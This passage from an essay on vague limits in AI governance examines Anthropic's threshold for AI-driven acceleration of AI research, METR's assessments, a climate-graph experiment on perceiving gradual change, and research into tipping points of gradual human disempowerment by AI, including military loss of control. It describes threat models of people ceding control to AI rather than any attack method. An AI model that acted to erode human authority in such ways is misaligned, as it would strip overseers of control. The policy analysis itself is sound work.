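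Another threshold, for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", was ambiguous as well as vague. Anthropic acknowledged in April that readers could take this to mean either that AI doubled the rate at which capabilities improved or that it doubled researchers' productivity. The company said it meant the former, which removed the ambiguity.

The later history of this threshold shows how much difference an exact number can make. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate. If computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means an improvement of about 81-fold. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly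 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the same report, the company admitted that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that July's models had not crossed the threshold. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had crossed it by November. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

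Part of this disagreement was about evidence, much of which Anthropic kept confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that a good deal of it had several plausible interpretations. But the threshold is also vague, despite its exact factor of 2, because the quantity it applies to is vague. To measure progress in "aggregate" capabilities, the company has to decide how much weight to give an improvement in programming relative to an improvement in something else. It must also be "plausible" that automation accounts for a "substantial" part of the doubling.

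Anthropic mentioned only the immature science of evaluation when it explained its zone of ambiguity. That seems to account for most of the ambiguity about biological weapons, where the company did not know how dangerous its models were. For research speed, the choice of words mattered at least as much. Anthropic did not say how much each source contributed, and nobody could give a percentage.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 also matters less than the attention it received might suggest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, although it thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. These judgments are consistent because METR describes the threshold as an early warning. The threshold is set short of the danger, as an epistemicist would recommend.

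Anthropic found such margins hard to specify. Its first policy included a sixfold buffer so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict the size of the buffer with its techniques. From then on, it required an argument that models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This requirement is easier to satisfy honestly, but it is as vague as the thresholds.

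Anthropic also decides where its lines are. Its chief executive and a senior official propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Many of the changes clarified the wording, but a supervaluationist would want limits to be set by someone with more authority than a company that writes its own limits, judges whether it has reached them and can rewrite them. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers have to justify the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough.

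Anthropic can also act without a threshold. The April revision made clear that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Such discretion avoids the problem of where to draw a line, but other companies and governments cannot plan around it as they could around a published limit.

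### Making a gradual loss visible

A limit is of little use if nobody notices that a country is approaching it. Climate researchers face the same problem with slow warming. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people take a gradual change more seriously when it is shown as data with only two values.

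Liu and colleagues recruited 799 Americans online and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen completely each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs, so that the trend was equally strong in both. Participants then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the average answers of the 766 people who passed the attention checks.

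| Question | Temperature graph | Lake graph |
|---|---|---|
| How much has climate change affected the town? | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| How much has the temperature changed? | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| How much has the frequency of freezing changed? | 6.4 | 7.5 |

People who saw the lake graph thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures themselves did. In a second experiment, with 235 participants and records from five real lakes, people rated the impact of climate change at 7.8 on average for lake data and 6.7 for temperatures.

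A further experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests why. They asked 392 people whether the data in a graph contained a point of pronounced change. The underlying trend was steady in every graph, so there was no such point, but 73% of those shown a lake graph thought there was one, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely about the year. In both groups, people who perceived a sudden change also rated the impact of climate change higher.

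Lake ice may also affect people more than temperatures do, because it determines whether they can skate. In a follow-up with 200 people, the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F". The wording made some difference when the trend was unclear but little when it was obvious. The effect seems real, but it was less than one point on a ten-point scale in the main experiment. Participants spent about two minutes looking at eighty years of data, and nobody tested whether they would act differently or whether the effect would last.

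Governments could apply the idea to handover by publishing a yes-or-no record for each institution. Every year, for example, an auditor could report whether the tax office had done a week's work without its AI systems. Several years of passes followed by several years of failures would probably worry people more than a slowly falling index of human capacity. The auditor would have to stipulate what counts as a pass, but that is easier than defining "disempowered".

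The same effect could mislead people about when they lost their influence. The experiment shows that people can agree fairly closely on the date of a sudden change that never took place. So if most voters came to agree that they lost their influence in 2034, an epistemicist could be wrong to treat their agreement as evidence of the cut-off. Liu and colleagues recommend showing two-valued and continuous data together, which would help people notice the trend and still see that it was gradual.

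### Searching for critical thresholds

Kulveit and colleagues ask researchers to find the thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised". Fujimoto and Benz make the same request about military AI, where they fear that people could lose control in steps too subtle to detect until they have ceded their authority. How useful this search would be depends on the kind of threshold researchers look for.

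Researchers don't need a theory of vagueness to look for tipping points in how institutions behave. For example, they could study how many experienced staff a power company can lose before restarting the grid by hand takes months instead of days. If recovery times rise steeply below forty engineers, that is a fact about power companies, and a government can set its limit at sixty to leave a margin.

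The theories disagree about what researchers are doing when they look for the step at which "critically compromised" begins to apply. An epistemicist expects the search to fail. A supervaluationist would treat any exact threshold the researchers announced as a proposal, which they should defend as one. A degree theorist would ask instead for a curve showing how influence declines and which losses are hardest to reverse. All three have reason to direct the research towards causes.

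Fujimoto and Benz also want a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. A definition would help people compare results, but choosing one is partly a decision about which forms of influence matter, and a simple count of human decisions could leave out the important ones. They recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to pass the warning on, but he correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites. An army could keep an officer in Petrov's post but remove his power to disobey, and a threshold based on the number of humans involved would not detect that loss.
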